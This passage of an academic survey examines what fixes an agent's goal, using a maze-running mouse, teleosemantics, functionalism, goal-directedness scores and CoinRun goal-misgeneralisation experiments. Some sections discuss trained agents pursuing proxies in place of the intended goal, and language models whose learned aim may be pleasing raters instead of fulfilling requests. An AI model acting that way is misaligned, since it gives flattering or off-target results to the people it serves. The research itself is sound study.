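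Another objection is that Millikan's theory makes contents too specific. A fly fed a frog only if the fly carried no dangerous infection and no crow was nearby, and our mouse reached its cheese only if no glass was in the way. The mouse's state would then seem to mean "cheese with no glass in front of it". If no training maze contained glass, the absence of glass was a background condition, like the oxygen that frogs need, and defenders of Millikan can exclude conditions that hold whether or not the state occurs. If some mazes did contain glass, Millikan can reply that the mouse's visual system received no information about the glass and so cannot have had the function of indicating it.

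Others try to avoid the choice. Nicholas Agar includes every property that contributed to selection, so the frog's state is about small, dark, moving frog food. The mouse's state would be about yellow cheese, so neither a sponge nor a white mozzarella would satisfy it. Manolo Martínez thinks the state is about the natural kind that explains why the properties occur together, which is flies for the frog and presumably cheese for the mouse. Karl Bergman accepts the indeterminacy, which he compares to vagueness, but thinks it doesn't spread to human beliefs and desires.

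Bergman's answer seems the most plausible for the mouse, because the other proposals each add a rule to the history, and the history gives no reason to prefer one rule over another. Neander defends her rule by arguing that it fits the science of vision, which holds that animals represent the surface features of things before anything deeper. That is a good reason to say "yellow" when we study how the mouse sees, but not when we study why the mouse was worth building. If Bergman is right about the mouse, there is also no fact about whether it turned left because it was after cheese or merely because it was after something yellow.

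### Desire as a way of learning

Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire gives reward a larger role. Tan defends it in *Can machines have desires?* and applies it to reinforcement learning. On this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to treat it as a reward. An agent treats something as a reward if representing it as having happened produces a learning signal. People who desire something are usually also disposed to act to get it and to feel pleasure when they get it. Tan regards these dispositions as effects of desire rather than part of it.

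Tan distinguishes reward from pleasure, citing a 1991 experiment in which Lamb and colleagues let heroin addicts in hospital earn an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. The patients did this for as little as 3.75 milligrams of morphine, a dose they rated as worthless, but not for salt water. Tan also describes a study in which Bao, Chan and Merzenich played a rat a tone and then stimulated its dopamine-releasing areas. The rat's auditory cortex reorganised to process that tone better, unless the researchers blocked the dopamine receptors there. So the signal that normally accompanies reward can change what an animal perceives as well as what it does.

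The morphine experiment is good evidence that reward doesn't require pleasure, but it gives no reason to separate reward from action, since pressing the lever is our evidence that the dose was rewarding. To separate them, Tan relies on Galen Strawson's imaginary Weather Watchers, which cannot move but hope for sunshine and dread storms. Someone who doubts that such creatures have rewards, or would learn from them, need not accept the theory.

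Tan concludes that actor-critic systems can plausibly have desires. In these systems, an actor chooses the moves, and a critic estimates future reward and produces an error from which both learn. This error seems to be the right kind of learning signal, but the theory also requires the agent to represent what it is rewarded for. In our mouse's training, the reward function detects the cheese, but the policy does not. If we count the reward function as part of the agent, the agent desires cheese. Otherwise, the learner receives only a number, and that number may be the best candidate for what it desires.

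The theory also implies that desire ends when training ends, as Dretske's account of pure desire did. So the desire could have caused the mouse's walk to the cheese after training only by shaping the weights earlier.

### Swampman and the random table

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined an accidental collision of particles producing an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks and talks as Davidson would have, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing. On standard teleosemantic theories, none of his states therefore has a function, so he has no beliefs or desires and his words mean nothing.

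With a very simple agent, we could produce such a case on purpose. The mouse that learned by Q-learning to go left at two forks has a table with four entries, for left and right at each fork. If we round each entry to the nearest tenth between 0 and 1, it can take eleven values, so there are 11⁴ = 14,641 possible tables. A computer that filled in tables at random would soon produce the same one as training, with 0.9 and 1 for the two left turns and 0 for the two right turns.

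A mouse that runs this random table and one that runs a copy of the trained table both go left twice, but the random mouse's state is about nothing. The copy has its values because of what the original's moves led to in training, much as an animal has its genes because of what they did for its ancestors. It therefore plausibly inherits the original's functions, and its state is about whatever the original's was about. A third engineer might test random tables until one led to cheese, and keep it for that reason. A mouse running that table would also go left twice, and its state would have a function because the table was selected for what it led to.

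The random mouse shows that these movements don't require content. Training still helped cause the trained mouse's movements through its weights, just as a locksmith's work helps cause a door to open, even if a scrap of metal that happened to have the key's shape would also open it. But the locksmith's work affects the lock only through the key's shape, and having been made for this lock adds nothing to that shape. If being directed at cheese consists in having a certain past, it seems likewise to add nothing to the weights.

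Defenders of teleosemantics have mostly tried to show that Swampman doesn't refute their theory of content. Neander argues that we ascribe functions to his eyes, and then thoughts to his brain, because in real life nothing so intricate arises without selection. Millikan thinks that sciences need kinds whose members are alike for a good reason. People resemble each other because they share a history, while Swampman resembles us by accident, so on her view he doesn't belong to our kind, however similar he is. Papineau holds that teleosemantics describes what content is in the actual world, and that merely possible creatures are irrelevant. Some critics answer that there are actual cases like Swampman. Random tables may be further examples, though we are much less tempted to credit a table with thoughts.

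Another option is to give up the appeal to history. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. On this view, Swampman's states could have content from the start, and perhaps the random mouse's could too, if finding cheese counts as a benefit to it. Shea objects that this approach produces too many functions, because almost anything would be useful in some circumstances. He adds that the future benefit of an outcome cannot explain why a system produces it now.

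*What really lives in the swamp?* accepts Millikan's point that Swampman may not be an example of a creature with representations, but finds another use for him. To learn whether a brain area contributes to a task, scientists can remove it and see whether the animal still performs the task. Philosophers can similarly remove a feature in imagination and see whether a type of scientific explanation still works. This test doesn't require the imaginary case to belong to the same kind as the real ones. If we remove the mouse's history but keep its table, our explanation of the two left turns works as before. We lose only the explanation of how the table came to have these values, and any reason to call the sponge a mistake.

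### What content explains, according to Shea

Shea agrees that a system with no history has no content, but he requires much less history than most. In his example, an earthquake in an engineer's workshop happens to assemble a robot that moves along a bench and always stops at a certain spot. At first, nothing makes this the right place to stop. If a fault caused the robot to stop somewhere else, we couldn't say whether it had failed at its old task or succeeded at a new one. But if the robot has recharged from a power source at that spot, stopping there helps to explain why it is still running. Stopping elsewhere is then a failure, which we can explain by an inner state that misrepresents where the robot is.

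Our random mouse could acquire a function in a similar way if we let it learn. It goes left twice and receives a reward of 1. Q-learning then corrects the two values by

α(0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9) = 0 and α(1 − 1) = 0,

so neither changes. The rewards still matter, because without them the values would begin to fall. After some passes, reward therefore helps to explain why the mouse still goes to the cheese, and on Shea's theory its state plausibly comes to be about cheese. Yet every number in its table is the same as on the day the computer wrote it.

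So Shea cannot be claiming that content adds something to the mechanism that moves the mouse. He thinks correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. A mouse that arrives at the sponge has failed because its state indicated cheese where there was none. In a reply to critics, Shea accepts that we explain some behaviour, such as the effects of a brain lesion, by the physical properties of inner states rather than their contents.

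Shea argues that even if the weights, the colour values and the layout of the maze explain every success and failure, an explanation that leaves out content misses real patterns. If we watched only the thumbs of a teenager playing a game on a phone, the movements would look random, but they make sense once we see the screen. The mouse also makes different moves from different starting squares, but they share a destination. A rifle has no such pattern. Pulling the trigger always moves the firing pin in the same way, so saying that the pin represents the finger would only relabel the mechanism.

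Peter Godfrey-Smith has compared content, as teleosemantics understands it, to a sleeping pill's power to make people sleep, which explains little about why someone fell asleep. Shea thinks his theory does better because it requires inner states to carry information about the world, or to stand in some similar relation to it. That relation explains how the mouse finds cheese, and gives us reason to expect that it will find it again while the maze stays the same.

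These are good reasons to talk about content, but they don't show that the content "cheese" is a cause. The pattern in the mouse's routes is just as clear if we say that they all lead to yellow. To test whether the content makes a difference to success, we can keep the maze the same and replace the trained mouse with an untrained duplicate, which changes the content. The duplicate also reaches the cheese, and the only difference is that this doesn't count as a success, because the duplicate has no history to make it one. As with the mice that swapped mazes, what the mouse gets depends on what is in the maze, and its training determines only whether it was supposed to get it.

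Shea's claim is more cautious than the one this test rejects. He accepts that content may be relevant only in the sense of Jackson and Pettit's program explanations, and he remains neutral on whether it is also efficacious. He names two obstacles to efficacy: content depends partly on history, and it is partly tied to the effects it is supposed to explain. But he rejects Egan's view that content is an interpretation that theorists add, because he thinks a system's relations to its surroundings are as real as its internal properties. He could be right about this even if, of the facts that make the mouse's state about cheese, only those that left a trace in its weights help cause its movements.

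### Language models

Goldstein and Levinstein use teleosemantics to argue that large language models represent the world. They hold that a configuration of weights has the function of reducing error in training, just as a biological trait has the function that natural selection favoured it for.

One objection is that a system trained only to predict words cannot have states whose function is to track anything else. Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" for related reasons. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world may be a good means of predicting words. Representing some physics, for example, would help a model continue a physics textbook. This reply seems right, because selection often favours a trait for doing one thing as a means to another. But it leads back to the problem of the frog. If a state helps to predict the textbook's next word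 by tracking a fact about gravity, training favoured it both for tracking gravity and for tracking what textbooks say about gravity, and the two nearly always went together.

Whether the text itself has meaning is a separate question. Goldstein and Levinstein mention Mandelkern and Linzen's suggestion that a model's words could have meaning because the model belongs to our linguistic community, even if it has no psychology. They also cite Mollo and Millière (2023) on this point.

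Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident that these models have desires. A model's behaviour results from learning to predict text, later training on ratings of its answers, its developers' standing instructions and what the user has just typed, and these may not combine into one set of goals. On a historical theory, each stage of training could give the model different functions. Shea allows for this in animals. When a rat learns to press a lever to stimulate its brain's reward centres, it acquires a function that natural selection would disfavour.

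A user can also ask for something that no one requested during training. Critics of Papineau raise the same difficulty about people. In their example, John wants to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, and no past selection can have favoured that desire for its effects. Papineau could reply that the desire combines concepts that acquired their contents in older desires and beliefs. Millikan holds that a new item can take its function from the mechanism that produces it. Her view suits language models well. If training favoured a mechanism for doing what users ask, a state it produces today could have the function of bringing about what the user has just requested, however unusual.

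But the later training rewarded answers that received high ratings, and doing what the user asked usually earned a high rating. The mechanism's function could therefore be to carry out requests or to please whoever rates the answers. As with yellow and cheese, both descriptions fit most of what the training rewarded. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves suggest that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind a model's varied behaviour.

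## Goals defined by role or by predictive success

The mouse with the random table makes the same two left turns as the trained mouse, but under most theories that base goals on history, it has no goal, at least until it starts to learn. Many people find this hard to accept, because we usually learn an agent's goal by watching it, without asking where the agent came from. Two theories define goals without using history. Functionalism defines a goal by what it does in combination with the agent's beliefs. Interpretationism holds that an agent has a goal if attributing the goal explains and predicts the agent's behaviour well. Under either theory, the random mouse can have whatever goal the trained mouse has.

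### What a goal does together with beliefs

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is the state that injury typically causes and that typically makes people cry out and avoid whatever hurt them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such states to nodes in a network. A node consists only of its links to other nodes, but whatever occupies it, such as a pattern of firing neurons, also has properties of its own. Different things can occupy the same node, so two creatures with very different insides can share a mental state.

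A desire by itself has hardly any typical effects on movement. Wanting cheese will send you left only if you also believe the cheese is on the left. The Q-learning mouse is too simple to illustrate this because its table links squares directly to moves. Suppose another mouse has a map, which marks where everything is, and a target register, which holds the code for one kind of thing. A planner uses both to find the shortest route to the target, and the mouse follows it. If the target is cheese and we move the cheese on the map from left to right, the mouse goes right. If we leave the map alone and change the target to water, the mouse goes wherever the map shows water. A functionalist could say that the map contains the mouse's beliefs and the register contains its desire.

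Functionalists define beliefs and desires together, so we can't infer either from a single movement. If a mouse turns left, it could want cheese and believe the cheese is on the left, or it could equally want to avoid cheese and believe the cheese is on the right. To tell which, we need to see how the mouse behaves when its belief changes but its desire doesn't, or the reverse.

### Roles that stop at the skin

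Philosophers sometimes distinguish a state's short-armed role from its long-armed role. The short-armed role of the mouse's state starts with the colour values that reach the network and ends with the scores for the mouse's moves. Its long-armed role starts with cheese in the maze and ends with the mouse's arrival at the cheese. The states of the mouse in the cheese maze and its duplicate in the wax maze have the same short-armed role but different long-armed roles.

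The short-armed role is a good candidate for a cause of the left turn, but it is a poor candidate for a goal because, like Block's conceptual role, it doesn't specify what would count as success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar suspicion about narrow content. The counterfeit quarter works as well as the real one in Dretske's vending machine, but it would be strange to infer that the two share a "narrow value", because whatever they share isn't much like the value of a coin.

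The long-armed role does specify cheese, without relying on any history of training. If we move a copy of the mouse to the wax maze, the copy's state comes to have the role of bringing it to wax. But it is unclear when this happens, because a role consists of typical causes and effects, and the theory doesn't determine how many lumps of wax the copy must reach before reaching wax is typical.

### The charge of emptiness

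If having cheese as a goal just means being in whatever state causes cheese-seeking, then saying that an agent seeks cheese because cheese is its goal tells us very little. Functionalism seems to explain behaviour in the same way as the doctor in a Molière play who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is the power to put people to sleep.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to turn this complaint into an argument that functional properties are not causes. If being F is nothing more than being a cause of G, then "Fs cause Gs" is true but means only that causes of G cause G. The first argument is that this link between F and G is necessary, so it can't be causal, because Hume held that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. The second requires an empirical law to connect every cause with its effect, whereas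 "causes of G cause G" is true by definition. Davidson's earlier reply, that we can always describe a cause in some independent way, doesn't apply to a functional property, which has no nature beyond its causal role. We can independently describe whatever fills that role, but the dispute is about the property of having the role.

One might reply by stressing the word "typically". A mouse can be after cheese and not move, perhaps because a wall is in the way, so the connection between the goal and the movement isn't strictly necessary. Beebee thinks this leaves a harder problem, the double-counting in her example of the cat on the keyboard. She starts with a plausible test of relevance. John greets Jane in an unusually jaunty voice, and Jane returns the greeting as usual but is surprised. If he had sounded as dour as he normally does, she would still have replied but would not have been surprised.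 By this test, his jauntiness is relevant to her surprise but not to her reply.

Without some restriction, however, the test counts far too many properties as causes. The pillowcases on Beebee's washing line have the disposition to move exactly as they are moving now in exactly this wind. Perhaps they would have moved differently without this disposition, but it would be odd to count it as a further factor once we have counted the wind and the cloth. Beebee rules out functional properties as causes for the same reason, whether or not their definitions guarantee the effect.

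Functionalists can reply in several ways. They can accept that only the role's occupant causes behaviour and give the goal a weaker explanatory role, as in Jackson and Pettit's program explanations. Or they can identify the goal with its occupant, as early functionalists such as David Lewis and David Armstrong did with mental states. The goal can then be described independently, as the pattern of numbers in the network. But then a mouse that finds cheese by colour and one that finds it by smell would no longer have the same goal. Others reject Hume's doctrine. Sydney Shoemaker, for example, holds that properties are individuated by the powers they confer, so a necessary link between a property and its effects is nothing unusual.

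Louise Antony and Joseph Levine propose looking for generalisations about functional states that are not true by definition. This seems the most promising reply for goals. Suppose we define the content of the target register by where the mouse goes when every path is open. We can then find out how far it will walk around a wall, whether it takes a longer detour for cheese than for water, and how soon it gives up. None of this follows from the definition. If we added these findings to the definition, one part of the role would still be evidence for the others. Even the doctor's answer has some content, since it implies that the opium, not the warm bed, put the patient to sleep.

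This reply works better for the short-armed role than for the long-armed one. If we define the goal by the mouse's arrival at cheese, citing the goal to explain the arrival is empty, but citing it to explain the left turn isn't, because the definition doesn't mention left turns. But the mouse in the wax maze makes the same turn with a different long-armed role, so the long-armed role explains nothing about the turn that the short-armed role doesn't.

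### Prediction as the test of a goal

Interpretationism goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) is about systems whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, and contrasts it with the physical stance, where we predict a system's behaviour from its physical properties, and the design stance, where we predict it from how the system is meant to work. An engineer could predict the mouse's turn from the voltages in the computer, or from the rule that the highest score wins. If we know that the mouse is after cheese and can see where the cheese is, we can predict the turn without knowing anything about computers.

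Such predictions are useful even if they are incomplete. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimates that in chess the intentional stance can usually eliminate only ninety per cent of the legal moves, which is still much better than guessing. On his view, an agent can have a goal without having a separate part that stores it. Whether the agent has the goal depends on how well attributing the goal to it predicts its behaviour, so we might be able to measure this.

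### Scoring the mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose such a measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In their simplest example, a mouse stands between two squares, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right. Its score is how much better than chance we can predict its moves by assuming that it optimises a given utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

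To make predictions, we need to know what a mouse with this utility function would do. We shouldn't assume that it always makes the best move, or a clumsy mouse could never count as being after cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that a mouse could reach, and for each level they use the most random policy that reaches it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its level of success. For a single decision, the policies have the form

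π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where s is what the mouse observes, d is its move, U is the utility and β is a number that determines how strongly the mouse prefers better moves. If β is 0, it moves at random. As β increases, it makes the best move more and more often, and if β is negative it prefers the worse move. The goal-directedness of the mouse's actual policy π is then

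MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[Σ_D (log π_β(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|))].

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". The sum runs over the mouse's decisions D, Pa_D is what each decision directly depends on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well the hypothesis predicts the decision, and the second measures how well random guessing predicts it. We choose the β that makes the hypothesis's predictions most accurate.

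Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β makes the predicted probability 0.8 as well, so e^β/(e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, which gives β = ln 2. The score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 (ln 2) |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| 50% of the time, at random | 0 |
| 20% of the time | 0.19 |
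| Never | 0.69 (ln 2) |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that their score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and that perfect avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than perfect success. Anyone who dislikes this result can give negative scores to policies that do worse than random ones.

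### The same score for cheese and yellow

A different utility function returns +1 for reaching the yellow lump and −1 for missing it. As long as all the cheese is yellow and nothing else is, each move has the same expected utility under this function as under the cheese function. The predicted probabilities are therefore the same, and so are the scores. A mouse that always goes to the yellow cheese scores 0.69 for both cheese and yellow.

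Adding a few sponges to the maze does not always separate the mouse's score for cheese from its score for yellow. Suppose that in one trial in ten the yellow lump is a sponge and the other square holds white mozzarella. The mouse always goes to the yellow lump, so its score for yellow is still 0.69. Its score for cheese depends on what information our model allows the choice to depend on. If the model allows the choice to depend on where the cheese is, the mouse gets it right 90% of the time and scores 0.37. If the model allows the choice to depend only on colour, going to yellow is the best available way of getting cheese, so the score for cheese is again 0.69. Under this second model, the score drops only if the yellow lump is a sponge in exactly half of the trials, when colour gives no information about cheese and the score is 0.

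The second model seems more accurate, since the mouse detects only colour. So the measure often can't distinguish a mouse that seeks yellow from one that seeks cheese but can't see it properly. Rajcic and Søgaard have the same disagreement with their sceptic.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables we consider. If we allow any utility function over an agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because we can always choose a function that rewards exactly what the agent does. They therefore think it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. They also prove that if an agent can affect one variable only through another, it is at least as goal-directed towards the second as towards the first, provided that we allow any utility function over each. If the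 mouse can affect its reward only by changing its position, its position will score at least as highly as its reward, so the measure can never show that the mouse pursues reward more than a certain position.

MacDermott and colleagues found a similar result in one of their experiments. An agent in a grid of four rows and ten columns has to get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They computed the best policy for goal regions of one, two, three and four squares. As the goal region grew from one square to four, the score for the reward function that the policy was optimal for fell from 37.8 to 18.9, while the score for the best utility function that a small neural network could find stayed between 32 and 36. This happens because the best policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks as though the agent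 cares only about those.

This is a measured example of the problem that Rajcic and Søgaard call granularity, in which behaviour fits both a broad goal and a narrower one. The measure favours the narrower goal because fewer policies do well at it, so success is better evidence. But this preference can be mistaken, and we would have to block the nearest squares to find out whether the agent would go to the others instead.

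### Attributing a goal and a world together

To calculate these scores, we have to know what the mouse's moves lead to in its actual maze. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, leave out the actual environment. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs and asks what it could be trying to do. The theorist answers with a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment that receives the system's actions, returns observations and produces a success signal that the system can't see. We may attribute a teleo-environment to the system if the system's policy is optimal there, meaning that no other policy has a higher chance of succeeding at least once. We attribute the goal and the world together, as the functionalist does with desires and beliefs.

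An example from McGregor and colleagues shows why it is difficult to separate an agent's beliefs from its goal. Suppose an agent's first step has a 0.9 probability of succeeding and leading to room X. Otherwise, it fails and leads to room Y. The agent can't tell the rooms apart. In room X it could succeed again by going left, and in room Y it could succeed for the first time by going right. Since a second success is worth nothing, the agent should go right, although it is probably in room X. If we ignored its goal, we might conclude from this move that it believed it was in room Y. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, we may always update the attributed beliefs as if the agent had not yet succeeded, even if it has.

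McGregor and colleagues also prove that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment. The proof only needs a world where the slightest departure from what the system does permanently ruins its chances. A mouse that walks in circles in a corner would then be a perfectly rational agent that believes it must do so. They doubt that such explanations will often be useful, but their framework cannot rank one attribution above another. It also cannot distinguish between equivalent beliefs, such as the belief that a jar contains seven biscuits and the belief that the square of the number of biscuits in it is 49.

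The two approaches disagree about the mice with identical weights. For McGregor and colleagues, the permissible attributions depend only on the policy, so both mice have the same ones, including one where the yellow lumps are cheese and one where they are wax. For MacDermott and colleagues, what the mouse is directed at can change when we move it. In the wax maze, a mouse that always reaches the wax scores 0.69 for wax and 0 for cheese, because nothing it does there affects whether it gets cheese. So identifying goals by predictive success doesn't settle whether goals are wide, which depends on whether an interpreter has to use the agent's actual surroundings.

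### Missing cheese and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard object that this kind of measure fails when a goal is beyond the agent's influence. In a maze with no cheese, every policy is equally good at getting cheese, so we can't distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about. They add the case of a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They conclude that, unless we qualify the definition, every agent is directed at everything it cannot affect.

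MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that the score in such cases is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this, but reply that all behaviours are then equally directed at the cheese, because none can score higher than 0. The behaviours are equal only in that none of them is directed at the cheese at all, which seems the right description of a mouse that wanders at random.

The score seems wrong, however, for a trained mouse that searches an empty maze corner by corner, because we would naturally say that it is still looking for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues could reply that the score measures only the evidence from a chosen set of variables, and that a lack of evidence doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. This reply is reasonable, but an interpretationist can't give it if they think that having a goal just is behaving as someone would predict from that goal in the present maze. They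 would have to include the mouse's behaviour in other mazes, and then say which other mazes count.

If we add a second mouse, and both mice can smell the cheese and watch each other, each one's move may depend on the other's. The causal graph then contains a loop, and the measure applies only to graphs without loops. Game theory has methods for such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Interpreting behaviour is also hard, because a mouse that sees the other walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the other is bluffing or just bad at following a smell, and a bluff depends on what the bluffer expects the observer to think. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that we should question whether goals inside individual agents are the right starting point. But the example mainly shows that the calculation is hard,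 since card players often bluff each other and this gives us no reason to doubt that each of them wants to win.

### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can't say whether a system is an agent until we have decided where the system ends and its environment begins, which causal variables to use, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call this set of four choices a reference frame.

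Abel and colleagues argue that every system with outputs behaves as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that always returns 0 is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. To rule out such interpretations, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple reward functions. They conclude that whether a system meaningfully has a goal depends on a reference point "whose choice is arbitrary".

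The mouse example supports much of this. Whether we could tell cheese from yellow depended on whether we drew the boundary around the mouse alone or around the mouse and its training. The score for cheese also changed when we allowed the mouse's choice to depend on more than colour. But "arbitrary" seems too strong, because Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible way to choose between frames. By that standard, the rock's supposed goal does badly, because it predicts nothing we couldn't predict from the rock's shape and weight.

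Something can also depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. For example, a passenger's speed may be zero relative to the train and a hundred kilometres an hour relative to the ground. The comparison with goals is imperfect, because physicists have exact rules for converting between frames and no one has such rules for goals. Abel and colleagues leave even a precise definition of their frames to later work.

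### Whether a pattern can be a cause

If a goal exists only relative to an interpreter, it is hard to see how the goal could cause anything. The mouse would have turned left even if nobody had ever interpreted its behaviour. Dennett would agree about the mouse, but he denies that the patterns we use to interpret behaviour exist only in the interpreter's mind.

He explains this with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed them all by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones and adding random noise, more to some pictures than to others. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. When there is only a little noise, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone can think of it. In the noisiest picture, the list of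 exceptions is so long that the rule saves nothing, so by this standard there is no longer a real pattern.

The same test applies to the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. A record of a thousand left-or-right moves takes 1,000 bits. If we already know where the cheese was each time, an efficient code needs only about 722 bits, plus a few to state the rule. The saving of 0.28 bits per move is the score of 0.19 converted from natural-logarithm units to bits. The pattern is therefore real by Dennett's standard, and the saving doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the mouse, but the rule "it usually goes to the yellow lump" saves exactly as many bits.

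Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, abstract points that scientists have good reason to use. He contrasts these points with the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. His position, which he calls mild realism, lies between Fodor's view that beliefs are structures in the brain and Richard Rorty's view that the pattern we describe as belief exists only in the observer's interpretation.

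Dretske, a realist about centres of gravity, pointed out that the Earth pulls on every part of the Moon and not just on its centre. His remark helps to show what sort of cause a pattern could be. We may say that a lorry tipped over because its centre of gravity was too high, and perhaps it would have stayed upright if we had loaded it with a lower one. But the forces on the lorry's parts tipped it over, and its centre of gravity did not add another force. Similarly, if we retrained the mouse to seek water, it would turn the other way. On accounts that require only this sort of difference, "it was after cheese" can causally explain the turn. But a goal in Dennett's sense is not an extra thing in the mouse that pushes it to the left.

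The charge of emptiness may also apply here. If the pattern consists only of the mouse's actual moves, using it to explain one of them is like saying a dot is black because it is part of a black bar. An interpretationist can avoid this by including in the pattern what the mouse would do in other mazes. Something must then make it true that the mouse would behave in those ways, and the obvious candidate is its policy.

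A policy can produce the pattern without containing anything that corresponds to the goal. A very large table could list the same moves that the mouse makes using a map and a target register, and both would score the same in every maze. But we could change the mouse's whole route at once by changing the target in its register, while to change the table's route we would have to rewrite its entries one by one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers who could work out the algorithm inside a network might be able to tell which variables it is directed at, even when its surroundings change.

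## Experiments on the inner states of trained agents

Researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent plans or looks up its actions in a large table, so they have begun to examine and change the inner states of trained agents. Much of this work grew out of earlier tests in which researchers changed only the agent's surroundings. In those tests, agents that had done well in training kept their skills but went to the wrong place, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

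### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The explanation that the agents were pursuing the coin fitted everything they did in training, but it gave the wrong prediction once the coin was moved.

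An agent that runs to the end could still have either of two goals, moving right or reaching the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so the wall wasn't its goal.

The agent's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and its estimates were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. The policy had learned from the same rewards in the same levels, yet it went right. If we had inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates, we would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

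Langosco and colleagues also tested agents in three kinds of maze.

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| A yellow line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

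In the third maze each chest took one key, so half the keys in the test were useless. The agent still made detours to collect them, which counts against the idea that it wanted keys only as a means of opening chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

A success rate alone can hide this kind of failure. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with the coin, the trained agent did not seek out the coin and continued moving right past it. It still got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from skill at avoiding lava and monsters rather than an interest in coins.

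Changing the training levels changes the result. Langosco and colleagues found that the agents did much better at test time when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) varied the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and their agent then found coins anywhere. These are pre-policy interventions, and they support Dretske's view that correlations in the environment help explain how an agent comes to be wired. An agent trained this way pursues something correlated with the coin rather than with the end of the level, though this could be just the coin's appearance.

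### Whether the agent is after yellow

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, doubted that the agents' choice of a yellow gem over a red line showed they had learned to look for yellow. They noticed that the original program shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The agents might therefore have sometimes chosen the gem because they couldn't detect the line.

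Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed this difference, reduced the mazes to five squares by five, and trained over 1,000 agents. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. Their training differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the training mazes. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

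Their explanation is that an agent receives each colour channel as a separate grid of numbers, and a yellow line shows up in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find it through either. An agent that relies on green cannot detect a pure red line against a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem. Given a choice between the yellow gem and a green line, it detects both and tends to go to the line. An agent that relies on red detects the gem but not the green line.

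If this explanation is right, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer yellow gems to red lines. They tended to, but the first preference accounted for only about 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, perhaps because it had also learned something about shape.

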